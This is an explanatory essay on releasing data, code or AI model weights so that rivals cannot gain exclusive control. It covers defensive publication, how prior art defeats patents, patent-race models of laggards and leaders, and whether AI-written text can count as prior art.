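# Releasing data, code or AI models to deny rivals exclusive control

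## What does it mean to publish something so that a rival cannot own it?

In February 1995 the American drug company Merck released its first 15,000 human gene sequences through GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. Merck had paid Washington University in St. Louis to produce them, and anyone, including Merck's competitors, could copy them for free. Drug and biotechnology companies did not normally do this, as the trade publication BioWorld noted in its report on the release.

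Merck's gift is an example of preemptive release, which means publishing something at least partly so that a rival cannot gain or keep exclusive control over it. Firms have done this with inventions, software and, more recently, AI models. Research funders and governments do it too.

### Exclusivity

Exclusivity is the power to keep others from using something. It can come from a patent, secrecy, a licence or a technical lead.

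A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Rebecca Eisenberg's *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (1996) gives the usual term as 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must describe the invention fully enough for others to make it. The invention must also be new and not obvious given the prior art, which means everything already public when the inventor applies.

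Secrecy needs no application and has no fixed term, but it ends when the information becomes public. The owner also has no claim against someone who discovers the same information independently. Secrecy suits products that customers can use without seeing the whole, such as a database that answers one query at a time.

A licence is a contract that sets the terms on which an owner gives others access, and those terms can extend well beyond what the owner has made. In the mid-1990s Human Genome Sciences held patents on very few of the gene sequences in its large private collection. Even so, Eisenberg reports, academics who wanted to see its unpublished sequences had to promise the company an exclusive licence to develop any resulting product.

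A firm with a technical lead can keep a product exclusive without any legal right, because nobody else can make it yet. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable freely downloadable AI models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A lead of that size is valuable, but the firm will lose it unless it keeps improving its product.

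Material is in the public domain when nobody has the right to withhold it from others. Much of what people loosely call "open" is not in the public domain, and software is the clearest example.

### Open source, complements and open weights

Companies that sell software have usually kept its source code, the text that programmers write, to themselves and shipped only a version that machines can run. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Its authors still hold the copyright because, as the Berkeley law professor Robert Merges explains in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (2004), a person who builds on public-domain material can claim rights in the new version. A company could therefore improve a public-domain program and restrict use of the improved version. Some open source licences guard against this with a condition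 called copyleft, which requires changed versions, when passed on, to stay open on the same terms.

When a company gives away code that it wrote or paid others to write, the reason is often that the code is a complement to something the company sells. A complement is a product that makes another more valuable, as cheap printers do for ink. A firm that earns its money on ink wants printers to be cheap, and may be content for them to be free.

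By the same reasoning, a firm whose business depends on its model has too much to lose by releasing it. One developer who took part in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) told the researchers that start-ups are unlikely to release their AI models because access to the model is their main product, whereas big companies have other services to sell. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, the owner of Facebook, which may treat advanced AI as a tool for other business goals.

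An AI model like those behind chatbots is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can reach a closed model only through the products or paid interface of its developer or the developer's partners.

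Openness is a matter of degree. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) place OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid interfaces towards the closed end and the downloadable Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba towards the open end. They also point out that Alibaba charges for hosting and running the Qwen models, so a company can release a model's weights and still earn revenue from it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls "open source AI" an imprecise term in its guide *AI openness*, because a model consists of code, documentation, data and weights, and a developer can open or restrict each of these separately. For example, someone who has the weights but not the training data can alter a model but could not rebuild it.

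### Property-preempting investments

Merges called spending of Merck's kind a "property-preempting investment", in which a firm pays to create something valuable and puts it straight into the public domain, where nobody can privatise it. The economist Harold Demsetz had argued in 1967 that when a resource becomes more valuable, people find it worthwhile to spend more on defining and enforcing ownership of it. Merges argued that preventing ownership also becomes more valuable, because ownership then costs everyone else more, and some of them will pay to stop it from arising.

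The reasoning fits into one inequality. Suppose a rival has a probability *p* of obtaining an exclusive right, and that this right would cost the firm *L* in fees, delays and lost sales. Let *c* be the cost of producing and publishing the material, and *K* what the firm could expect to earn by keeping it for itself. If publication removes the threat entirely, it pays when

*pL* > *c* + *K*.

Merges argues that stronger rights raise *L*. But they also tend to raise *K*, since the firm could own the thing too. So stronger rights should lead to more preemptive release only among firms that stand to lose more from others' ownership than they could gain from their own. Merges quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who put Merck in this position because he judged that the gene fragments were worth far more for blocking others than for use.

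Merges's essay is better evidence that firms sometimes invest on a large scale to keep rivals from owning something than that they invest more whenever rights get stronger. He relies mostly on a few large cases from genomics and software, and the one series he counts fell as rights got stronger. US law at the time let an inventor register an invention so that it counted as prior art while giving up the patent. The number of these registrations fell from 850 in 1986–1990 to 636 in the next five years and 536 in the seven years after that. They had little appeal partly because other countries did not recognise the early date that made them useful.

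Companies had long used the same basic tactic, known as defensive publication. Henkel and Pangerl (2008), in *Defensive Publishing*, define it as publishing an invention to create prior art and so prevent patents on it. IBM had run a bulletin for this since 1958. Merges regards this older practice as a way for firms to salvage inventions they did not think worth patenting. In the cases that interested him, however, publication was the purpose of the project from the start.

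He concluded that lawmakers should hesitate to weaken patents where private firms are already working around them, though he conceded that such efforts would not offset every excess of the patent system. Eisenberg, who had examined the Merck episode eight years earlier, was warier, and thought it would be foolish to count on the private sector to enrich the public domain while public research institutions pursued patents.

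### How a release can work

Publishing a discovery can block rivals from patenting it, because they can no longer claim it as new. The SNP Consortium, made up mainly of drug companies, used this method from 1999 to try to keep hundreds of thousands of single nucleotide polymorphisms (one-letter differences in DNA between people, useful as markers for disease) from being patented. The method depends on patent law, so it does nothing against a rival's secrets or technical lead, and it comes too late if the rival has already applied for a patent.

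A release can also supply a free substitute for what a rival sells. The rival keeps its rights and secrets, but its customers have less reason to pay. Eisenberg expected Merck's free sequences to have this effect on companies that sold access to private gene databases, since a prospective subscriber might hesitate to sign a restrictive agreement if comparable data would soon be free. The effect depends on how closely the substitute matches the rival's product. The private databases were larger and better annotated at the time, so their owners still had something to sell.

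A release can also bind the releaser, so that users trust the product. A customer who builds a business on another company's technology has to worry about what that company will charge later. When IBM invested in Linux, an open source operating system, it gave up the power to exploit customers who adopted it, and Merges argues that this made Linux attractive next to Microsoft's Windows. But the commitment covers only what has already been released. Xu and colleagues recount that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Anyone who had downloaded Llama could keep it but had no claim on its successor.

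### Who releases

Some releases come from competitors who have fallen behind. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, imagines two firms designing a computer chip. One has a design 10% faster than anything on the market, which would earn it a patent. The other's design is only 5% faster, too little for a patent, but publishing it can make the rival's improvement look too small to deserve one either. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, observed that in the race to sequence DNA, it was often the laggards who praised the public domain. This kind of openness is fragile, because a laggard that takes the lead loses this reason to publish.

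Others publish because they would otherwise have to pay for the material. Eisenberg argued that the drug companies in the SNP Consortium were more like potential customers of the firms assembling private collections than rivals to them. They wanted to use the markers cheaply in developing drugs, not sell them, and that interest lasts as long as they need the markers, whoever is ahead.

Public funders can have a similar worry about cost. The agencies that paid for the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, were also likely to pay for later research that used the results, so private ownership of the genome would have raised their costs. Governments may also have aims beyond saving money. The OECD connects the spread of open-weight models from the United States, China and France with national strategies for technological sovereignty and influence. But public bodies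 do not always favour release. In 1991 the US government's National Institutes of Health applied for patents on gene fragments.

An organisation can have more than one of these reasons. Merck started its project after at least two private firms had gained a significant lead in collecting gene fragments, and it also needed such data to find drugs.

### Three tests for each case

Three questions apply to every case: what shows the releaser's motive, whether the rival actually lost exclusivity, and who else felt the effects.

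A releaser's stated motive is weak evidence of its actual motive, because a release that hurts a rival usually does some public good as well, and the releaser will naturally talk about the good. Observers also often describe open source contributions as altruistic. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) attributes this partly to conventional valuation methods, which cannot handle a product that has no price and that people copy without limit.

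Merck gave a commercial but benign account of its motives. Bennett Shapiro, one of its research executives, told a 1996 workshop that Merck supported only a tiny fraction of the world's biomedical research and gained by sharing its results with the rest, according to the National Research Council's *Intellectual Property Rights and Research Tools in Molecular Biology* (1997). Journalists gave a sharper account. Hoke, in *Misguided Expectations?*, reported that Merck sponsored a competitor to a private gene database out of anger that its terms excluded industrial scientists. Some observers suspected Merck of trying to ruin the value of what its commercial rivals had already bought. All of these can be true at once. Merges makes a similar point about company scientists, who publish to advance their careers, build their firm's reputation and gain access to other people's knowledge, and sometimes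 also to spoil a patent.

A releaser's actions are better evidence of its aims than its statements. One clue is what it keeps closed. Merck gave away gene sequences, but its business rested on exclusive rights in the drugs it hoped to develop. Another clue is what a releaser will give up to pursue one aim over another. The SNP Consortium said openly that it wanted its markers free of other people's patents, and it held them back until it had mapped them, because earlier publication might have helped outsiders to patent them. An organisation that cared only about getting data to scientists quickly would not have waited.

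It is hard to tell how much of a rival's loss was caused by the release and how much would have happened anyway. The US patent office had already rejected the National Institutes of Health's claims on gene fragments of unknown function, so a later shortage of patents on such fragments would not, by itself, prove that Merck's publication prevented them. A release can even strengthen the rival. Eisenberg notes that a competitor who keeps its own data secret while reading everybody else's will always know at least as much as one who publishes.

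Publishing also affects people outside the rivalry. Free gene data helped academic scientists with little money and companies that had contributed nothing. A published AI model reaches an even more mixed public, including people who may misuse it. The OECD's list of risks includes automated cyberattacks and the creation of intimate images without consent. Once the weights are published, users can get round the developer's safeguards, and the developer has effectively lost control over how people use the model.

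## How does a publication stop someone else's patent?

Patent examiners judge an application claim by claim. A claim is a one-sentence statement of something the inventor wants to control, as Bence and Spiegel (2019) explain in *A Breed Apart*, a guide for plant breeders who want to keep others from patenting their varieties. Each claim must separately be new and not obvious, so a publication can defeat some of a rival's claims but not others.

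Suppose nobody has ever put nutshell in a bicycle brake pad. A small company, Arden, publishes an article describing a rubber pad that contains 10% ground walnut shell and grips well in the rain. The article includes the full recipe, with the temperature and time for curing the rubber. Three months later a larger company, Birch, applies for a patent on the same pad, which it developed independently.

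### Novelty and obviousness

A claim fails the novelty test if a single earlier publication describes everything in it. The US Patent and Trademark Office wrote in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the earlier disclosure "must teach every element required by the claim". Birch's claim to a rubber pad with 10% walnut shell fails this test. A broader claim to a pad containing any ground nutshell would also fail, because it would cover Arden's pad.

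Birch might instead claim a pad made with almond shell. Arden never mentioned almonds, so this claim is new, but the examiner can still reject it as obvious. To judge obviousness, the examiner can combine several publications and ask what a person with ordinary skill in the field would have made of them together. If an old handbook on abrasives lists walnut and almond shell as interchangeable, a competent brake engineer would have expected the almond pad to work, and the claim fails. The slower chip in Parchomovsky's example would also block its rival by making it obvious.

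Birch has also found that a little wax doubles the life of the walnut pad. Arden's article did not mention wax, and engineers had assumed that wax would make brakes slip. The waxed pad is therefore both new and not obvious, so Birch can probably patent it.

### Enough detail to make the thing

A publication counts against a claim's novelty only if it gives a skilled reader enough information to make the invention without undue experimentation, a requirement lawyers call enablement. If Arden had written only that nutshell makes brakes grip better in the rain, engineers might have needed a year of trial and error to make a pad that did not crumble. In that case, the article would not defeat even the identical claim for lack of novelty.

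In practice, the enablement rule favours the publisher. American patent examiners presume that a published description works unless the applicant shows that it doesn't. Even if the description doesn't produce a working product, what it does explain can still be used to show that an invention is obvious. A patent must support the full breadth of what it claims, whereas an article that explains how to make a walnut-shell pad is enough to defeat a claim to all nutshell pads.

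### What counts as published

The publication must also be accessible to the public. US law generally bars patents on inventions that someone has already described in print, used publicly, put on sale or otherwise made available. A document counts if interested people in the field could find it with reasonable diligence. An article in a paywalled journal qualifies, and a social media post may. Bence and Spiegel describe a case in which a court refused to count student theses because the only index to them was a set of cards, sorted by author and kept in a shoebox in a college chemistry library. In another case, a court accepted a paper whose author had handed out six copies after presenting it to a conference audience of 50 to 100.

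A confidential report does not stop someone else's patent, however many people inside a company have read it. Inventing something first is not enough either. Bence and Spiegel imagine a breeder who develops polka-dot broccoli and wants neither to patent it nor to let a competitor do so. Growing the broccoli privately would not stop the competitor from getting a patent.

### Why dates matter

Arden's article can block a patent only if it comes out early enough, and the United States changed its rule on timing in 2013. Suppose Birch built its walnut pad in January and recorded the work in a dated laboratory notebook, Arden published in March, and Birch applied in June. Under the old first-to-invent system, Birch could have used the notebook to prove that it had the invention before Arden's article appeared, and the article would not have blocked the patent. But an article published more than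 a year before the application would have barred the patent even if Birch had invented the pad first.

The America Invents Act of 2011 replaced this with a first-inventor-to-file system for applications filed on or after 16 March 2013. Birch's notebook no longer helps, because Arden's article came out before Birch filed. A laggard therefore only has to publish before the leader applies, whereas earlier it generally had to publish before the leader made its discovery. It usually won't know when the leader applies, because patent offices keep most applications secret for about 18 months. Arden could publish its article and learn a year later that Birch had already filed.

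Publishing can also prevent Arden from getting its own patent. The United States has a one-year grace period during which an inventor's own disclosure does not count against them, so Arden could publish in March, block Birch, and still apply for an American patent by the following March. In Europe and most other places, publication would immediately end Arden's chance of a patent, although some countries, such as Japan, also have grace periods. The American rule can protect Birch too. If Birch had described the pad publicly in February and applied in June, neither its own description nor Arden's later article on the same pad would count against it in the United States.

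A publication in one country is prior art almost everywhere, but patents are national. A company that wants protection in thirty countries needs a patent in force in each.

### Where companies publish

A firm that publishes defensively wants an outlet that publishes quickly, provides a reliable date, and is likely to be searched by patent examiners. Scientific journals are visible but can be slow. Peer review takes three months or less for about two thirds of manuscripts in the sciences, but a rival could still file a patent application in that time.

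IBM published short descriptions of inventions quickly in its Technical Disclosure Bulletin, which ran until 1998. The journal *Research Disclosure*, founded in 1960, prints descriptions for any company for a fee and will leave out the source, so that competitors learn about the invention but not who is working on it. Online databases have since taken over much of this work. IP.com runs a commercial one that date-stamps each document, and Technical Disclosure Commons, which Google uses heavily, is free.

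All of these outlets show the invention to rivals as soon as it is published, but the registrations that Merges counted, in which an inventor gave up the patent, could defeat applications that rivals filed before publication. The US Congress created them in 1984 as Statutory Invention Registrations. The inventor filed an ordinary patent application, and once the patent office published it as a registration, it counted as prior art from the day of filing. If Arden had filed in March and the office had published the registration the next year, Birch's June application would have failed because of a document that nobody at Birch could have read in June. The SNP Consortium used registrations for its genetic markers.

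Congress abolished the statutory invention registration in the America Invents Act, with effect from March 2013. By then it had little purpose, because since late 2000 the US patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not it grants them. A published application counts against other people's later applications from its own filing date. A company can therefore file an ordinary application and abandon it once the office has published it. If the company withdraws the application too early for it to be published, it does not block anyone in this way. The method is weaker in Europe, because an earlier application that was still secret when the rival filed counts only if it was a European one, and only against the novelty of the rival's claims.

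A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2025 would limit prior art and end the automatic publication of patent applications, according to the text reproduced on congress.wiki. Ending automatic publication would close this route to anyone whose application the patent office did not later publish or grant.

### What laggards did after 2013

If the 2013 change gave laggards longer to block a leader, they would be expected to publish more after it. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) tested this on 821 listed American companies across 462 patent classes. It compared 2008–2010 with 2013–2015, leaving out the two years between when the law was signed and when it took effect because companies might already have been adjusting.

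They classified companies separately in each patent class, because a company can lead in one technology and trail in another. They called a company a laggard in a class if it was still filing there but the class's share of its patents was in the bottom quarter among companies active in the class. IBM was a laggard in aeroplanes and helicopters, which accounted for 0.004% of its patents, against 9.4% of Boeing's. They counted each company's scientific papers in the three research fields that patents in the class cited most often.

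After the law changed, companies' publications in the classes where they lagged rose by 2.5% relative to their other classes. The two groups of classes had moved in parallel before the law, and when the researchers shuffled the laggard labels at random within each company 1,000 times, the average effect was close to zero. The law should have mattered more to companies with few foreign patents, because other countries already gave patents to the first to file. Those companies raised their publications by 9.0%, against 2.2% for companies with more foreign patents.

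This is good evidence that the law changed what companies published, but weaker evidence that they published to block rivals. The increase was concentrated among companies with more debt, at 2.8% or 3.5% depending on the measure, and was not statistically significant among the rest. A company short of money might publish a discovery because it could not afford to patent it, and any harm to a rival would then be a side effect. Laggards also filed fewer patents in their weak classes after 2013, as this explanation would predict, but part of that drop may come from how the study defined a laggard. A company counted as lagging in a class only if it had filed there before the change, whereas many of the comparison classes had no earlier filings, so their numbers could not fall.

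Valentine and her colleagues also found that where a company lagged, among rejections of other companies' applications, the share based on lack of novelty rose by 1.2 percentage points and the share based on obviousness rose by 5 points. They concluded that the strategy was at least partly effective, but they did not trace any rejection to a laggard's paper. If the new law caused more rejections in some technologies than others for unrelated reasons, their comparison could also reflect that. Rejected applicants also often narrow their claims and try again. The version published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025 reached the same main conclusions on publications and rejections.

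### How a publication can fail

A publication can be valid prior art and still fail to stop a patent if the examiner never sees it. Bence and Spiegel warn that USPTO searches miss many defensive publications. A plant breeder might describe a new variety in a seed catalogue, for example, where an examiner is unlikely to look. One advantage of filing a patent application and then abandoning it is that examiners are used to searching patents, so they are more likely to find it.

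The publisher does not have to rely on the examiner's search, because US law lets outsiders send relevant publications to the patent office while an application is pending. They must do so within certain time limits, and they have to notice the application first. Applicants must also disclose any important prior art they know about, but they have no duty to search for it. *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (Akopyan, 2026) argues that using an AI tool can create a duty to disclose because of the information it shows the applicant. On this view, if a chatbot shows Birch's lawyer the Arden article, the lawyer cannot ignore it.

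Patent offices have their own AI search tools. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot, open to at most 1,600 applications, that sends applicants the results of an AI search before examination starts. According to JD Supra's *5 in ’25*, the office trained the tool on patent data, including patents, published applications and citations, so it may be better at finding patents than articles or company bulletins. The European Patent Office's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* describes a broader tool that covers both patents and other literature.

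If the office grants the patent anyway, Arden can still use its article to challenge it, but that can be expensive. Valentine and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate from a lawyers' association that a patent trial costs $700,000 even when less than $1 million is at stake. The main benefit of publishing early is that it can prevent such a dispute, so a small company that ends up in court has lost much of that benefit.

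Even if the examiner finds a publication, it blocks only what it discloses or makes obvious. Birch could still patent the waxed pad, and Arden would then need Birch's permission to add wax to a pad that Arden had made public. To prevent this, a careful publisher describes as many variations as it can, but listing them may not be enough. If Arden had written that pads could contain between 5% and 30% of any nutshell, and Birch then discovered that 17% pistachio shell made them last ten times longer, Birch might still get a patent on that mixture because the result was unexpected. Describing variations in more detail closes more of these gaps, but it also helps Birch find the ones that remain.

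Publishing also doesn't give Arden the right to make its own pad. If someone already holds a patent on all brake pads that contain plant fibre, that patent still applies after Arden publishes.

### Can a machine write prior art?

Machines can list variations on an invention much faster than people can. In 2016, the art project *All Prior Art* began using a computer to recombine text from existing patents and publishing the results, with the stated aim of making the ideas in them unpatentable. Much of its output is close to nonsense. *AI-Generated Prior Art*, a post by Solve Intelligence, which sells AI tools to patent lawyers, cites the project as an example of machine output that may not be enabling. Modern language models could write much more plausible descriptions, and a company could use them to publish a very large number of variations on a rival's invention.

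It is unsettled whether machine-written documents should count as prior art. In a 2024 notice, the USPTO acknowledged that the current presumption that a publication works applies regardless of who or what wrote it, and asked the public whether that should change. It also asked whether the law requires a human author, what to do about false statements in AI output, and whether there could be so much machine-written material that a diligent researcher could no longer find what was relevant. The last question matters because a document that people cannot reasonably find is not a publication in the legal sense. A company that published ten million machine-written variations might make each one harder to find and so less useful as prior art, like the theses in the shoebox.

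The notice was not guidance, and the office's later guidance on AI and inventors, from November 2025, does not answer these questions. It applies the same test of inventorship whether or not the inventor used AI. AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers, points out in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI Assisted Inventions* that the guidance sets no standards on disclosure or inventiveness. The guidance binds only the office's examiners, and IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) notes that the courts can take a different view.

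An AI system's output may still stop a human from getting a patent, even though a US appeals court held in 2022 that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The statutory test is whether the invention was already described in a publication or otherwise public, and the statute does not mention the author. On that reading, a language model's description counts if it is public and detailed enough. The argument against counting it concerns the imaginary skilled person whom the law presumes to know everything in the field. That presumption was always a fiction, but it becomes harder to defend when no human has read, let alone checked, most of what has been published.

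Japan has not settled whether AI output can count as prior art either. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* reports that the government's 2025 intellectual property programme called for conclusions from a patent subcommittee whose list of issues includes which references examiners may cite. In June 2026, Maeda's *AIと特許法* ("AI and patent law") still listed whether AI output can be a cited invention as one of the three main questions that AI raises for Japanese patent law.

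AI could also help ordinary publications block more patent claims, because the obviousness test depends on what a skilled person could do. If brake engineers routinely used AI systems that could suggest almond shell, or even wax, after reading Arden's article, more of Birch's claims would look obvious. Some speakers at a 2022 USPTO meeting thought that AI would raise the expected level of skill. AIPPI's proposed standard is more cautious, and would assume that the skilled person uses AI only where the average person in the field would be expected to. An article like Arden's might then block more claims in chemistry or software than in a trade where few people use AI.

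## When does a firm gain more by publishing than by racing?

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day. Bell won it and started a successful company, and few people now remember Gray (IPWatchdog, *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, 2020). Economists long treated patent races this way, with one winner and no further role for the loser. Parchomovsky pointed out that a firm that is losing can publish what it knows, and if that is enough to make the winner's invention look obvious, nobody gets the patent. Whether the firm should publish depends on what it would earn by doing so and what it would earn by continuing to race.

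### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two firms are racing to patent the same drug. The patent is worth 100 to the firm that gets it and nothing to the other. Finishing the research costs each firm 10. If neither gets a patent, both can sell the drug, but each earns only 15 because competition pushes the price down.

Let *p* be a firm's own chance of winning the race. Racing then yields 100*p* − 10 on average. A firm that publishes its results ends the race, saves the 10 and earns 15. Publishing is therefore better when

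15 > 100*p* − 10,

which is true whenever *p* is below 0.25.

A laggard with a 0.2 chance of winning expects 10 from racing and 15 from publishing, so it publishes. A leader with a 0.8 chance expects 70 from racing and does not want to publish. The laggard's article cuts the leader's expected profit from 70 to 15, so the leader would pay up to 55 to stop it. The laggard gains 5 by publishing, so it would accept any payment above 5 to keep racing instead. Any payment between 5 and 55 leaves both firms better off than publication would.

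The laggard's gain from publishing is easily lost. If publishing has only a two-thirds chance of blocking the patent, and the laggard gets nothing when it fails, publishing is worth 10 on average, the same as racing. The 15 is also optimistic, because Parchomovsky concedes that other companies can use the published information too. If they enter the market and each firm's profit falls to 5, publishing is better than racing only when the laggard's chance of winning is below 0.15.

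### Publishing to spoil the race

Parchomovsky modelled the race as a dice game. Each firm pays $1 to roll a die with three 1s and three 4s. Both firms see the results, and each can then pay another $1 to roll again. The numbers stand for steps beyond the prior art, and a patent requires at least six, so a firm needs two 4s. The patent earns its holder $20 and leaves the other firm with nothing. But a firm that has rolled one 4 and one 1 can publish its five steps. A rival with two 4s is then only three steps ahead of the new prior art, so neither firm gets a patent and each earns $8.

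| | Without publishing | With publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a patent | 44% | 19% |
| Chance that a firm publishes | 0% | 25% |
| Research spending, both firms | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Average profit per firm | $2.88 | $2.13 |

Research spending rises because a firm whose first roll is a 1 now has a reason to continue. It can no longer win the patent, but if its rival has rolled a 4, another $1 buys a one-in-four chance of earning $8 by spoiling the rival's patent.

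Parchomovsky then gave one firm a better die, which shows a 4 two times out of three. In that version, the chance to publish raises the weaker firm's average profit from $2.39 to $2.50 and cuts the stronger firm's from about $6.11 to $4.16. He concluded that the effect on society is mixed, because publication makes knowledge free earlier but can also discourage the firm most likely to succeed and draw money into research by firms that mainly hope to stop that firm.

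Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that laggards would publish for this reason very often. In their main model, a laggard that publishes stays in the race for whatever is still patentable. Let *x* be the value of the full patent, *a* the fraction of that value left after publication, *v* what the laggard can earn from the part that is now free to all, and *b* its chance of overtaking the leader. Publishing pays when

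*v* > *b*(1 − *a*)*x*.

The right-hand side is the laggard's expected loss, since the patent it blocks by publishing might have been its own. With the figures from the worked example and nothing left to patent, the condition fails, because 15 is less than 0.2 × 100. The laggard in that example came out ahead only because publishing also let it stop spending.

Lichtman and colleagues also objected that a laggard with little to lose by publishing could seldom block the leader, because the old first-to-invent rule usually protected a leader that had already made the invention. The 2013 change in American law removed most of this protection, and Parchomovsky had predicted that such a change would favour publishers. But the economic objection from Lichtman and colleagues still stands, because a laggard with a real chance of winning gives up that chance when it publishes.

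### Publishing to make a rival quit

Lichtman and colleagues thought that leaders had better reasons to publish than laggards did. Suppose that continuing the race costs each firm 35, the patent is worth 100, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning. The leader expects a profit of 25 and the laggard 5, so both continue. The leader then publishes part of its research. This lowers the value of the remaining patent to 70 and raises the laggard's chance of winning from 40% to 45%. The laggard would now expect to win 31.5 (45% of 70) by spending 35, so it quits. The leader has no competition left and expects a profit of 70 − 35 = 35, which is 10 more than before.

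A leader can also publish to show how far ahead it is. In their other example, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning but believes it has a 60% chance. The leader's publication corrects this mistake, and the laggard drops out even though it has learned something useful. Publishing lowers the patent's value from 100 to 85 but raises the leader's expected profit from 45 to 50.

The tactic works only against a rival that is already close to quitting. In the worked example at the start of this section, the laggard would quit only if the patent's value fell below 50. The leader could then expect less than 40, compared with 70 if it published nothing. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When the remaining development is cheap and competition between the finished products is not too strong, disclosure cannot deter a rival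 and may help it, so the leader publishes nothing.

A leader that only wants to show rivals its position may not need to publish. It could demonstrate the technology to them privately, which would be just as convincing and less likely to count against its own patent. Public tests can sometimes serve the same purpose. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1877, an inventor had tested a new kind of pavement on a major avenue in Boston for six years. Any rival could have gone to look at the road, but the court held that the test was an experiment and did not prevent a patent.

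There is some evidence that rivals respond to disclosures this way. Valentine and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang of drug companies that published clinical trial results. Other companies became less likely to start trials in an area after a leader published there, and more likely to after a laggard did. This fits the idea that a leader's disclosure can scare rivals off. It is weak evidence about spoiling patents, because a trial result can discourage a competitor without changing what anyone can patent.

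### Publishing to make the race longer

A firm may also publish because it wants the patent for itself but needs more time. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, start from the fact that a publication raises the standard for a patent for everybody. An invention that would have earned a patent before may no longer be a big enough advance, so both firms have to do more research.

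In the worked example, suppose the laggard publishes just enough to make the current version of the drug unpatentable, and a better version would cost each firm another 10. If the extra time raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.4, its expected profit is 40 − 20 = 20, compared with 15 from publishing everything and 10 from racing without publishing. The leader's expected profit falls from 70 to 40. If the extra time raised its chance only to 0.3, the laggard would do better to publish everything.

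A longer race can also suit a leader because it raises the cost of competing and can discourage a trailing firm from trying hard, according to *Disclosure and Investment as Strategies in the Patent Race*.

The three accounts predict different behaviour after publication. Parchomovsky's laggard gives up the patent and settles for being free to sell the product. In the model of Lichtman and colleagues, the leader publishes, its rival leaves the race, and the leader then applies for a narrower patent. Baker and Mezzetti's firms publish and keep competing. If a company publishes in a field and later patents there, its behaviour is therefore weak evidence for Parchomovsky's account, though Parchomovsky notes that the laggard may go on to patent improvements.

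### Why the leader does not simply pay

In the worked example, the leader and the laggard could share a gain of 50 by agreeing that the laggard will not publish. If such deals were easy to make, there would be few spoiling publications. Parchomovsky thought the deals would be rare because firms keep their research secret. A leader cannot easily tell which threats are real, and once it has paid one rival, others may make threats too.

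Lichtman and colleagues were less sure. Selling secret information is usually hard because buyers want to see it first, and then they no longer need to pay. A laggard that is ready to publish avoids this problem because it can show the buyer the finished article and publish it if the talks fail.

They still saw other obstacles to a deal. The firms may disagree about what the patent is worth or how to divide the gain, and the laggard has little time to negotiate, because the leader can end the threat by filing for the patent. The laggard may also be bluffing. If its chance of winning is 0.3 rather than 0.2, it earns 20 by racing and only 15 by publishing, so it would not publish, but the leader cannot tell which chance is correct. Paying a competitor not to publish may break antitrust law. Even a leader that could make a deal might refuse, because the prospect of payment would attract new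 firms to the race.

Parchomovsky suggested that the leader could protect itself by publishing first and applying for its patent within a year. Lichtman and colleagues called this a mistake because, under the law at the time, a later article by the laggard could still have counted against the leader's application. The current American grace period protects the leader against later articles on the same invention, but publishing before filing usually prevents it from getting a European patent.

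### Does the laggard know that it is losing?

Merges thought these models made unrealistic assumptions. A spoiler has to know where it stands in the race and predict how much it must publish to make the leader's invention legally obvious. He doubted that many firms could do either with confidence.

A firm can choose between publishing and racing without knowing exactly how far behind it is, as long as it doesn't consistently underestimate its chance of winning. In the worked example, the profit from racing rises in a straight line with that chance, *p*, so only the firm's average estimate matters. A laggard that thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 should act as if it were 0.2. But a firm that believes *p* is 0.2 when it is really 0.5 gives up an expected 40 from racing in exchange for 15 from publishing.

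Firms learn about each other's research by hiring each other's researchers, talking to people in the field and reading patents. In a survey that Valentine and colleagues cite, about 62% of scientists in American industrial laboratories called publications a moderately or very important source of information about competitors' research, compared with 51% for informal exchange and 49% for patents. In their own study, laggards increased their publications more where inventors moved between firms more often, as one would expect if firms need some knowledge of their rivals before they can use publication against them.

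It is harder to predict whether a publication will make a rival's invention obvious. A firm can reduce the risk of publishing too little by publishing more than it thinks it needs to, but then it gives away more. Parchomovsky argued that hindsight helps the publisher, because people who already know about an invention tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. He had no direct test of this in patent cases. Lichtman and colleagues warned that a laggard's article may instead help the leader. Courts treat other people's failure to make an invention as evidence that it was not obvious, and the article may show that a capable competitor was trying and had not succeeded.

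### Customers rather than competitors

Lichtman and colleagues cited Eisenberg's work on genomics as evidence that trailing firms published to thwart their rivals' patents. But in a reply to Parchomovsky that Merges quotes, Eisenberg herself argued that neither the SNP Consortium nor the Human Genome Project quite fitted his spoiler model, because their backers were more like future customers who wanted to keep costs down.

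A customer makes a different calculation from a laggard. Suppose a drug company needs a set of genetic markers for its research and has no plan to sell them. It thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will patent them and charge it 20, so its expected cost is 16. If it can produce and publish the markers for 10, its expected gain is 6. This gain doesn't depend on its chance of winning a race or its position relative to other firms. The company also has less reason than a laggard to accept payment for not publishing, because it wants cheap access to the markers, though a firm seeking the patent could offer it a free licence.

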